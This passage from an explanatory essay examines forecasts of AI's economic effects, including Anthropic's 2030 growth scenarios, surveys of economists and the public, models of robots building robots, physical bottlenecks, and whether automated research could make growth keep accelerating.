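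This is close to the model's exact figure of 8.3 percent, and about two-thirds of the gain comes from extra capital. If AI augmented workers without automating anything, the same saving per task would raise GDP by about 5 percent in the model's simplified equations.

The GDP figure therefore depends on how quickly the country can build data centres and other equipment. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent rise in what owners can charge for its use. They acknowledge that five years of saving at historical rates would not provide this much capital, but argue that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two and raise the money worldwide. If capital responds only a third as strongly, the GDP gain falls from 8.3 to 6.4 percent, and average wages are lower than they would be without AI. If investors supply as much capital as firms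 want at an unchanged return, the gain is 10 percent.

### The three scenarios

The scenarios differ in how much AI can do, how widely firms use it, how much it saves, how much of the work it does without people, and how hard it is for displaced workers to find new jobs.

| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people's tasks that AI performs | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
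| Productivity gain on those tasks | | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| TFP, compared with no AI | | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

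In the modest scenario, AI adds about ten months of ordinary growth over four years, which would be hard to notice. In the extreme scenario, GDP is a third higher, but workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, so practically all of the gain goes to the owners of capital. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than without AI, and wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher because workers for those jobs have become scarce.

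The growth rates in the table cover a single year, the fastest in each scenario. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4 percent in the final year but averages only about 6.7 percent over the six years from 2024. The final-year rate is so high because AI's spread through cognitive work follows an S-shaped curve and is then on the steep part. By 2030, AI is doing almost half of that work, so this source of growth would later shrink unless AI kept getting cheaper or spread to physical jobs.

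The MIT Stone Center converted the TFP gains in the three scenarios into annual rates of 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 points. At 0.51 points, the substantial scenario is slightly less optimistic than Aghion and Bunel's forecast of 0.68 points. Its growth figure of 5.4 percent looks much higher because it is GDP growth in the best year, while the 0.68 points are AI's average contribution to TFP over ten years.

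Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and do not present them as predictions. We cannot tell from current national statistics which scenario we are in, even if it is the extreme one, because all three start from the same position in mid-2026 and hardly separate before the end of 2027.

The model also leaves out advances in robotics, which is the main reason it stops in 2030. It includes AI's effect on research, but this adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity in every scenario. It excludes recessions, financial crises and the extra demand from building data centres.

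Finally, the scenarios come from an AI company, which benefits if people expect its products to transform the economy. However, the equations and inputs are public, and the modest scenario is only slightly above Acemoglu's forecast. Some of the inputs also come from records of how people use Claude, and Claude's users may not be typical. Anthropic reports that some outside economists who reviewed the model saw the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what is already visible in the data.

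### Where the formula stops being reliable

Hulten's theorem is a first-order approximation that treats spending patterns as fixed while costs fall. It works well for small changes. In the substantial scenario, the formula gives 0.032 and the exact answer is 0.029. In the extreme scenario, it gives 0.144 and the exact answer, leaving out the small effect of research, is about 0.122.

The formula overstates the gains from very large savings. If AI did the same 30 percent of tasks as in the extreme scenario, but at a hundredth of the original cost, TFP would more than double according to the formula. The model's exact equation gives a rise of only about 42 percent, and even if those tasks cost nothing, the rise would be 49 percent. As a task gets cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their money on it, so each further saving raises TFP by less. The strength of this effect depends on how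 easily cheap tasks can replace expensive ones.

The formula can also underestimate growth, because it counts only savings on work people already do. It omits new products and discoveries that AI makes possible.

Even generous inputs do not produce explosive growth. If AI did all cognitive work at half its present cost, the model's equation would give a TFP gain of about 26 percent, or 2.3 percentage points a year over ten years. GDP would rise by more than that because of extra capital, but the gain would still come only once. Growth of 30 percent a year for many years would have to come from something outside the equation, such as robots or much faster research.

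### What economists and the public expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports forecasts of US growth from 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities ran the study from October 2025 to February 2026.

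Participants gave one forecast based on everything they expected and others that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and robots can help in any home or factory. The table shows each group's median forecast of annual GDP growth.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
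|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All four groups expect growth of about 2.5 percent until 2030, slightly more than most official forecasts. On average, the economists gave a 61 percent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress, including a 14 percent chance to rapid progress. But they think the economy will take a long time to respond, as it did with electricity and personal computers. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

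The economists forecast 3.3 percent annual growth under rapid progress, less than half the average of roughly 7.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2029 in Anthropic's extreme scenario. Their forecast is lower even though the AI they had to imagine is more capable because it includes robots. Timing may explain part of the gap, since AI could meet the survey's definition of rapid progress as late as the end of 2030. Their forecast of 3.5 percent for the late 2040s is more informative, because firms would by then have had 15 years to adopt the technology.

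The survey, however, asked about growth in 2025–2029 and 2045–2049 but not in between, so it would miss an AI boom in the 2030s that had ended by 2045. The economists were also unsure about growth in the rapid scenario. Their median range for the late 2040s was 1 to 7 percent, with a 10 percent chance of growth below that range and a 10 percent chance of growth above it.

Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreement about long-run growth came more from differing views of what very capable AI would do to the economy than from differing views of how capable AI will become. Better tests of AI's abilities would therefore settle only part of the argument. However, only 147 of the almost 4,900 experts they contacted completed the survey, which took about eight hours.

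Anthropic took an indirect approach to public opinion. In August 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do, how much people would use it at work and how much time it would save, but did not ask about GDP. Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into their model and calculated what they implied for the economy.

Among the 3,259 people who answered all the questions needed, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6 percent higher in 2030 than without AI and growth of 5.3 percent in the final year. A quarter of these respondents gave answers that implied a GDP gain of about 3 percent or less, and another quarter gave answers that implied 19 percent or more. About 30 percent of adults thought AI would save no time even on a task that suits it, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time.

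The result depends heavily on one survey question. Respondents saw a list of eight tasks, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and said when AI would be able to do each one. For the typical cognitive worker, the answers implied that AI could do 71 percent of knowledge work by 2030. But when these workers were asked about their own jobs, their median answer was 27 percent of their hours. If the model had used that figure for everyone, the formula's TFP gain would have been about 60 percent smaller.

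The public's direct forecasts of growth are also lower than those the model calculates from the public's views on AI. The median calculated from Anthropic's survey is roughly 3.7 percent a year for 2025–2029, while the public in the Chicago Fed study forecast 2.4 percent. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the surveys took place at least six months apart and AI improved a great deal in between. People may also expect AI to be very capable without expecting it to make the economy grow much faster, as most of the economists do.

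## Whether robots and AI could fit decades of growth into a few years

The forecasts for 2030 mostly leave out robots and treat AI's savings as a one-time gain. People who expect decades of growth within a few years instead envision machines doing nearly all work, including building more machines. Economic theory allows very fast growth under those conditions. But such growth would require far more investment than today or machines that produce much more relative to their cost, and the humanoid robots on sale in 2026 can do little useful work.

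### Compressed science and compressed output

The best-known version of the claim is about medicine. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei predicted a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. That period begins once AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work by itself for weeks. Amodei argues that a few discoveries, such as gene editing, drive more than half of all progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten times as often. He thinks a century of progress in one year is very unlikely, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

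Amodei is less confident about economic growth, which depends more on laws, governments and people's habits. The essay's "dream scenario" of 20 percent annual growth applies only to developing countries. Several East Asian economies grew by about 10 percent a year while catching up with richer ones. The United States has no richer country to copy, so we can infer little about American growth from the scenario.

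Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the claim to technology as a whole. They think that once AI matches human researchers, a century of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. This is an average across fields, and they point out that it could happen even if medicine made no progress, provided that mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough. Progress of that kind could add little to GDP, because proving a theorem doesn't in itself produce more goods, such as houses. A cheap vaccine also adds little if it replaces years of expensive treatment.

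Output could also grow quickly without new science. Forethought calls this an "industrial explosion", in which robots build factories, power plants and more robots, and production doubles every few years or even months. Musk's forecast of triple-digit growth is closer to this claim because it is about output rather than discoveries.

To see what compression would mean for GDP, we can take ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and fit *N* years of it into *M* years:

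annual growth = 1.02^(*N*/*M*) − 1

| Ordinary growth | Fitted into | Annual growth needed | Output at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 10 years | 10.4% | 2.7 times |
| 30 years | 5 years | 12.6% | 1.8 times |
| 100 years | 10 years | 21.9% | 7.2 times |
| 100 years | 5 years | 48.6% | 7.2 times |

Thirty years of growth in five therefore falls within the range of 10 to 15 percent a year that Amodei has since said AI could bring. A century of growth in a decade would be a tenfold speed-up, while explosive growth requires just over 13 times. That comparison depends on the starting rate, however. Total world output has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, and fitting a century of that growth into a decade would take 34 percent a year, which would count as explosive. Triple-digit growth, as Musk describes it, would fit at least 35 years of ordinary American growth into each year.

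### What changes when machines replace workers

If a bakery has ten bakers and ten ovens, an eleventh oven adds little without another baker, and a twentieth adds almost nothing. The same is true of a whole country, so an economy can't grow for long just by adding equipment. Rich countries keep growing mainly because technology makes each worker more productive.

If a robot could do the baker's job, the owner could buy an oven and a robot together, and each pair would add as much bread as the one before. Output would then rise in proportion to capital:

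*Y* = *A* × *K*

Here *Y* is yearly output, *K* is the value of all machines, buildings and software, and *A* is the output that each dollar of capital produces in a year. If *A* stays the same, output grows as fast as the capital stock:

growth = (share of output invested × *A*) − depreciation

If capital is worth 3.5 years of output, *A* is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. An economy that invests 20 percent of its output then adds 5.7 percent to its capital stock each year. If 5 percent of the stock wears out each year, the economy grows 0.7 percent a year. That is lower than today's growth because the calculation leaves out improvements in technology. Investing half of output raises growth to 9.3 percent a year.

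| Capital is worth | 20% of output invested | 50% invested | 80% invested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 years of output | 0.7% | 9.3% | 17.9% |
| 2 years of output | 5% | 20% | 35% |
| 1 year of output | 15% | 45% | 75% |

If the capital stock is 3.5 times annual output, fitting 30 years of growth into five would require investing 62 percent of output. Fitting a century of growth into a decade would require 94 percent, leaving 6 percent for consumption. Replacing workers with robots and AI lets growth continue indefinitely, but growth becomes fast only if people invest much more or capital becomes much more productive.

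In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, the standard review of these models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) describe *A* as the number of machines that a machine can build in a year. They conclude that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, except in economies that save very little or have a very low *A*. An economy with today's investment and today's *A* would fall under that exception. However, they expect *A* to rise. Companies have more reason to improve machines once a shortage of workers no longer holds the machines back. If *A* keeps rising, the growth rate rises too, and the number of robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

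*A* could also rise because artificial workers are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, estimated that enough computing hardware to match a human brain cost about $15,000. They calculate that if $15,000 buys a worker as productive as the average American, an economy that invests 20 percent of its output can grow by 30 percent a year. In the simple formula, that growth requires capital to produce at least 1.5 times its own value every year, about five times as much as in the example above. The $15,000 estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain and excludes robot bodies.

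The share of output invested might rise as well. Trammell and Korinek note that people who live on profits save more than people who live on wages. Automation could therefore raise saving by moving income from workers to owners. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines the point at which automated production can pay for its own expansion without workers' savings. Reaching that point depends on both the technology and what owners do with their profits. Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory permits explosive growth, but they doubt five assumptions, including that firms will invest enough and find buyers for what they make.

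Lack of demand probably wouldn't stop the first few doublings of output. Giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, according to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). But people who have lost their wages can buy those goods only if they own capital or receive income from someone who does.

### How fast robots could build robots

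A population of robots can grow without human help only if it builds new robots faster than the old ones wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) expresses this as a ratio of the two rates, and growth is self-sustaining when the ratio is above 1. If robots last eight years, for example, each has to build more than one new robot in that time. The ratio may depend on how many robots there are, so a population too small to sustain itself could start to grow on its own once people had built enough robots.

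Robots also need steel, electricity, chips and factories, so the speed of growth depends on all the industries that supply them. Binder estimated this speed from the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The calculation replaces workers with robots and computing power and adds the equipment each industry needs. It then finds the fastest rate at which all industries could expand together if they reinvested everything. Binder concludes that physical output could double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it were reinvested, with no new technology beyond the automation.

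*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, from Binder's longer series, shows how the result depends on working hours and saving. Output doubles every 1.2 years if plants run as intensively as they could in a national emergency, and it doubles every 9 months if they never stop. These figures allow for costlier mining and for construction delays. With an illustrative allowance for consumption, the doubling times rise to 2.2 and 1.2 years.

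A doubling every 1.2 years is much faster than the simple formula gives at a capital-output ratio of 3.5, even with all output invested. It corresponds to a ratio of about 1.5. The lower ratio is reasonable because much of a country's capital is houses, shops and offices, which don't produce more capital, whereas Binder's fastest-growing economy makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings and runs its factories for longer hours. Growth in that economy's physical output can't be read as GDP growth, because if machines become abundant, their prices collapse. Doubling the number of machines then adds much less than 100 percent to the value of output.

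Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, also consider full automation, and Binder cites their work as broadly consistent with a doubling time of about a year. They expect the industrial explosion to start later than the acceleration in AI research and to proceed more slowly. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology takes one to four years to do so. Building a robot also takes longer than improving a program.

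The economy would need several years to reach its full growth rate, because it doesn't currently make enough of the machines that make other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models this transition, using energy production as a stand-in for the size of the economy. If half of output is invested and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. If 30 percent is invested and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes just under seven years.

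Doubling in 4.3 years means growing about 17 percent a year, more than enough to fit 30 years of ordinary growth into five. The model supports the claim, but the five years begin only when machines can do all the work. It also assumes that a planner chooses every investment with perfect foresight, whereas real companies build the wrong factories and wait to see whether demand will last. On the other hand, it assumes that production methods don't change. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* models methods redesigned for robots and estimates that a fully reinvesting economy could eventually double every four to eight months.

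### Energy, materials, construction and permits

Energy is the tightest physical limit in these estimates. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* estimates that an economy with redesigned factories can double in about seven months on fossil fuels but needs about 17 months on solar power with current technology. The solar power industry takes 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, far longer than steel mills or toolmakers take. According to the same analysis, lighter, short-lived panels could take only about ten days to generate the energy used to make them, but the design depends on solar cells that nobody yet produces at scale.

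The supply of sunlight does not yet limit growth. Trammell and Korinek point out that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface, and that natural resources account for less than 5 percent of income. They also show how a fixed resource such as land would slow growth. If land's share of income is 5 percent and machines do all the work, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as TFP, so TFP growth of 1 percent a year leads to output growth of 20 percent a year. But if capital starts out worth 3.5 years of output and people invest 20 percent of output, growth in this model takes more than a century to reach even 10 percent a year.

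Some materials would run short, starting with oil, because building four times today's capital stock would use up most of the reserves. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent, and at ten times today's output, extracting each tonne might take more than three times as much equipment. Binder replies that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow overall growth, and that aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

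That reply is less convincing for products whose production takes years to expand at any price than for materials that suppliers can get more of by paying more. In the discussion of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a reader argued that advanced chips could be the main bottleneck because of their complexity and long lead times. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the capital needed, but a part that makes up a tiny fraction of total costs can still stop production. Binder also acknowledged not having studied chips in detail and said that the model's broad sectors might hide a shortage.

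Construction time matters more when the rest of the economy grows faster. In an economy that doubles every ten months, a factory that takes two years to build ties up resources that could have more than quadrupled elsewhere. According to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a new plant takes 6 to 9 months in China when builders hurry, but two years or more in most Western countries. Converting an existing American car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could build a factory in three to six months, but nobody has tested this yet.

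Permits and regulation may be a bigger obstacle than geology. Binder argues that they can only delay the build-out, because if one state or country forbids it, another will collect the profits. Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that governments could restrict AI for long without lasting worldwide coordination, but they count regulation among the serious reasons for uncertainty. Nuclear power is a counterexample, since many countries could have gained from building more of it, yet Amodei lists it among the technologies that work well but have had much less effect because of regulation or misplaced fears. Governments would face more competitive pressure than they did over nuclear power if their neighbours were doubling output every two years. But even delays that make no difference by 2100 matter a great deal to a claim about five or ten years.

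### Robots in 2026

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It also made about 570,000 robotic arms, mostly for factories. Production of humanoids has been doubling every six months, while production of arms has been doubling only every eight years. The humanoid trend is hard to extrapolate because it starts from almost nothing, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity.

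Tesla has yet to show that it can mass-produce its humanoid robot, Optimus. On 22 July 2026, it told investors that it was still installing its first production lines. By then it had not disclosed any verified units from those lines, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Musk said that Optimus would be harder to scale up than any product Tesla had made, because "everything on the robot is new" and the company has no existing supply chain for it.

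Humanoid robots are limited less by their cost than by their ability. The parts for one humanoid typically cost $30,000 to $150,000, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour worth $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, and a $150,000 robot in about seven months. Companies would buy enormous numbers of such robots at either price, but current robots can't do the work.

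Physical work could take much longer to automate than office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example in which computers take over a cognitive task after 11.5 years and a physical one after 92. The gap comes largely from assuming that computing power grows by about 20 percent a year and that an hour of physical work takes 10 million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work. If computing power instead multiplied by 2.5 each year, roughly the recent pace for running AI models, the physical task would take about 20 years. The computing assumed for physical work is also nearly 300 times the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu use for a whole human brain. The example is therefore weak evidence for an 80-year delay, though it still gives good reason to expect some delay.

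Even if capable robot software arrived soon, factories would need time to increase production. The most immediate bottleneck is reducers, the precision gears in a robot's joints. Current reducer production would limit the world to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if every suitable gear went into one. Denain and Rivière looked at past surges in demand, including wartime demand for tanks and aircraft, and found that output then grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast per year as before. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Their estimates leave out robots that help build other robots, which could speed up later stages.

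Making ten million robots a year would require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's Texas plants, which the world could easily build. If each robot worked around the clock and did the work of four people, a year's production would replace 40 million workers. That is about a quarter of the American labour force, but only 2 percent of the two billion manual workers worldwide. Todd calculates in *How quickly could robots scale up?* that going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if production doubled annually. It would take eight and a half years if production somehow kept doubling every six months, as it has in recent years.

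## Whether automated research would make growth keep accelerating

Robots that build robots could make an economy grow fast, but in the simple formula *Y* = *A* × *K*, growth keeps speeding up only if technology keeps making capital more productive. Some economists think this could happen if AI speeds up research, research raises output, and output pays for more AI. If machines do all the work, the mathematics supports accelerating growth under fairly ordinary assumptions. But with the usual estimate of how quickly ideas become harder to find, the timing could be anywhere from about six years to most of a century. At the AI companies, an outside assessment found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, while Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up.

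### The loop before and after 1880

The argument has four premises. First, new ideas raise output, because any number of people can use a better method at once. Second, higher output pays for more research. Third, AI lets research effort grow as fast as output, since a company can buy computers to run more AI researchers instead of waiting for universities to train people. Fourth, the extra research more than makes up for new ideas becoming harder to find. Few economists dispute that ideas raise output or that richer countries can afford more research, so most of the disagreement is about how much research AI can do and how hard new ideas are to find.

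Davidson argues that a similar loop operated for thousands of years, with people in place of AI. Better farming fed more people, and more people came up with more ideas. In Roodman's data, growth in world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE and kept speeding up until shortly after 1900. From about 1880, people had fewer children as they grew richer, so extra output no longer led to extra people, and growth soon stopped accelerating. The number of researchers has grown exponentially over the past 80 years, but growth in output per person has only held steady. If the number of researchers grows more slowly as populations level off, economic growth should slow too. Davidson therefore considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible this century.

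The economist Benjamin Jones, in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, considers growth of 30 percent a year very unlikely. Davidson's historical case is that growth has risen tenfold before, from 0.3 to 3 percent, so it might do so again. Jones replies that this ratio depends almost entirely on the starting rate, which nobody knows well. If growth was once 0.03 percent, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was once zero, the ratio is infinite. We can say with more confidence that growth has risen by about 3 percentage points, and it has never jumped by close to 30. By Jones's arithmetic, 25 years of 30 percent growth would make people about 1,000 times richer, whereas Americans today are only about 100 times richer than people on the edge of starvation.

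Davidson answers that an economist in 1600 could have dismissed 3 percent growth in the same way, and would have been wrong. Davidson also points out that some people already consume more than $1 million of goods and services a year, about 100 times the world average. Bringing everyone to that level in 18 years would take growth of 30 percent a year but would not require any new kinds of product. However, the world would have to produce 100 times as much, and some of what rich people buy, such as houses in the best locations, is scarce by nature.

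The lack of a precedent is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show whether the loop would start again. The history is also uncertain. Jones mentions that growth may have stayed near zero until the nineteenth century and then jumped, which would fit a gradual loop between population and ideas less well. So the case for acceleration depends mainly on how research works.

### The idea equation

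Economists usually describe research with an equation like this one:

new ideas per year = *ν* × *R*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

*R* is research input, *A* is the stock of ideas (the level of technology) and *ν* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra research helps. If *λ* is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they find only 41 percent more, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent *φ* measures how past ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if earlier discoveries make research easier, as the microscope did in biology, and negative if research gets harder because people have already found the easy ideas.

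Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of *A* = *ν* × *R*^*λ* ÷ *A*^(1−*φ*)

If *φ* is below 1, technology grows more slowly as *A* gets larger unless research input also rises. Now suppose that research input grows in proportion to the stock of ideas. This could happen if every improvement in AI software let the same computers run more AI researchers. Replacing *R* with a multiple of *A* gives

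growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ*+*φ*−1)

Growth accelerates if the exponent is positive, which means that

*λ* ÷ (1 − *φ*) > 1

This ratio is the percentage by which a lasting 1 percent increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) provide the standard estimate for the whole US economy. Korinek and colleagues use that estimate to put the ratio at 1 ÷ 2.86, or about 0.35. Erdil and Besiroglu use about 0.32, because they measure ideas by their effect on TFP rather than on labour productivity. At 0.32, research effort has to grow by about 3 percent a year to keep TFP growing by 1 percent.

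An economy with a ratio of 0.35 can still gain from more research, but each round of feedback adds less than the one before. Suppose AI doubles research effort. The stock of ideas eventually rises by 27 percent. If that raises research effort by another 27 percent, ideas rise by a further 9 percent, then by 3 percent, and so on, for a total gain of about 45 percent. With a ratio of 1.2, the first doubling would multiply the stock of ideas by 2.3, the next round would multiply it by 2.7, and each later round would add more than the one before.

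Even a very large increase in research effort wouldn't produce lasting acceleration by itself. If today's effort yields TFP growth of 1 percent a year and *λ* is 1, ten times the effort would at first yield 10 percent. But if effort then stayed level, TFP growth would fall below 3 percent within eight years, because researchers would use up the easier ideas faster. The billion virtual scientists that Clark describes would increase the world's scientific workforce about a hundredfold. At a ratio of 0.32, this would eventually make technology a little over four times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which is an enormous gain in its level but not a lasting increase in its growth rate.

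### Why a low ratio does not rule out acceleration

So far, the loop has run only through ideas. In a fully automated economy, extra output also pays for more machines, which do the work of extra people. Erdil and Besiroglu add this by writing output as *Y* = *A* × *K*^*β*, where *β* measures how strongly output responds to more capital. Growth then accelerates if

*λ* ÷ (1 − *φ*) + *β* > 1

With a ratio of 0.32, this requires *β* to be above 0.68. If machines do everything, *β* should be close to 1, because a second identical set of factories, robots and computers should produce about as much as the first. Scarce land might reduce it to 0.95. At that value, if society doubles both its machines and its research, the machines multiply output by 1.93 and the new ideas eventually multiply it by another 1.25. The total increase is 2.4 times, which is more than enough to double both again.

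Workers are still essential today, and capital's 40 percent share of income suggests a *β* of about 0.4. The same doubling would raise output only 1.6 times, so the loop would fade. The condition can explain why growth has been steady for the past century and why automation could change that. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion from a range of growth models.

We can't work out from the condition alone how long the acceleration would take, but we can estimate it by combining the idea equation with the example economy from the previous section. In that economy, capital starts out worth 3.5 years of output and 5 percent of it wears out each year. We assume that *β* and *λ* are both 1, that research gets a constant share of output, and that today's research effort yields TFP growth of 1 percent a year. We measure time from the point when machines can do all work, including research.

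| Share of output invested | Research effort at the start | Growth reaches 30% a year after |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Today's | More than 90 years |
| 20% | Ten times today's | About 30 years |
| 50% | Today's | About 23 years |
| 50% | Ten times today's | About 6 years |

Growth becomes explosive in every row, but within a decade only if people invest half of what they produce and AI also immediately increases research effort tenfold. An economy that started with more productive capital, like the one in Binder's estimates, would reach explosive growth sooner. It would take longer if new factories took years to build or researchers had to wait for experiments.

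Erdil and Besiroglu review three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. They regard the idea equation as fairly strong evidence for acceleration, because such models can explain why growth sped up before 1900 and has been steady since. They also give some weight to the view that growth depends more on institutions, such as laws and property rights, than on the number of workers and researchers. They conclude that the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century are "about even", and that nobody should be highly confident either way. This estimate accounts for uncertainty about both whether AI will become capable enough and how the economy would respond. By their account, Davidson tentatively put the chance of explosive growth at 30 percent if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

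### Links between research fields

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) model an economy in which advances in one field help research in others, instead of using a single equation that treats chip design, medicine and farming as one field. Better AI software can design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Both can speed up research elsewhere, and the extra output can pay for more computers and more research. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the research in other fields leads to an economic singularity within six years.

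We can see how 5 percent could matter by looking at just software and chips. The amount of AI research that a fixed budget buys depends on both the efficiency of the software and the computing power of the chips. If AI does all software research and a fraction *f* of chip research, the two fields together accelerate when

software ratio + *f* × chip ratio > 1

Each ratio is *λ* ÷ (1 − *φ*) for that field. The ratio for chips has been far higher than the economy-wide ratio of 0.32. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year for decades while research effort grew by about 7 percent, which implies a ratio of about 5. Automating 5 percent of chip research then adds 0.25 to the sum, so the ratio for software has to be only 0.75. At the economy-wide ratio, automating the same share of research would add less than 0.02. Reinvested output lowers the requirement further, because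 a richer economy can buy more chips.

The result therefore depends heavily on the figure for chips. If chipmakers are approaching physical limits and the ratio has fallen to 1, automating 5 percent of their research adds only 0.05, and the software ratio has to be 0.95. The short formula also assumes that more AI research can partly make up for a shortage of human research in the same field. If it can't, that shortage will limit progress in chips however much research AI does in the automated 5 percent.

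The software ratio is even harder to estimate. When progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Davidson and Hadshar think the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles at least once a year. If efficiency had doubled each year while research effort grew by 50 percent a year, the ratio would be about 1.7, and software progress could accelerate by itself. But AI researchers also use computers for experiments. If we count that computing as research effort and the total had tripled each year, the ratio would be about 0.6, and even a ratio of 5 for chips wouldn't make up the difference at 5 percent automation.

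These growth rates for research effort are only examples, but they show that the choice of what to count can decide whether the model predicts a singularity. The six-year result is best read as showing that a singularity doesn't require AI to automate the whole economy first. It doesn't forecast when one would start, since AI doesn't yet do all software research.

### Why Anthropic's model finds almost no effect

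Anthropic's economic model produces a very different result, even though Anton Korinek co-wrote both papers. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI. GDP is 32 percent higher in the same scenario, so almost none of that gain comes from faster research.

Much of the difference comes from how research is funded in the model. The research budget is a share of GDP that AI doesn't change, so when AI makes GDP 32 percent higher, research input is also 32 percent higher. In the faster rows of the table above, AI instead multiplies the number of researchers tenfold.

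The low ratio and the short horizon reduce the effect further. At a ratio of 0.35, the extra research would eventually make the stock of ideas about 10 percent larger, but this would take decades. By 2030, the stock is growing by about 2.2 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent, but most of that rise in the growth rate comes in the last year or two, too late to add much to the stock by then. If research input had risen tenfold in mid-2026, the stock of ideas would be roughly a third larger by 2030 under the same equation. That assumes ten times the effort produces ideas ten times as fast, which is optimistic for any field that depends on slow experiments.

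The model also leaves out the most important link in the singularity argument, that new ideas improve AI. Korinek and colleagues set the path of AI's abilities in advance for each scenario, so any speed-up from AI contributing to its own development is already part of the assumption. They acknowledge that their model can't produce a singularity and that its estimate of the effect on innovation is probably a lower bound. The 0.6 percent is a reasonable estimate of what a larger economy would add through ordinary research spending in less than four years, but it isn't evidence that automated AI research would have little effect.

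### Research speed at AI companies

The feedback loop should appear first at AI companies, because their researchers use AI heavily to build more AI. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment.

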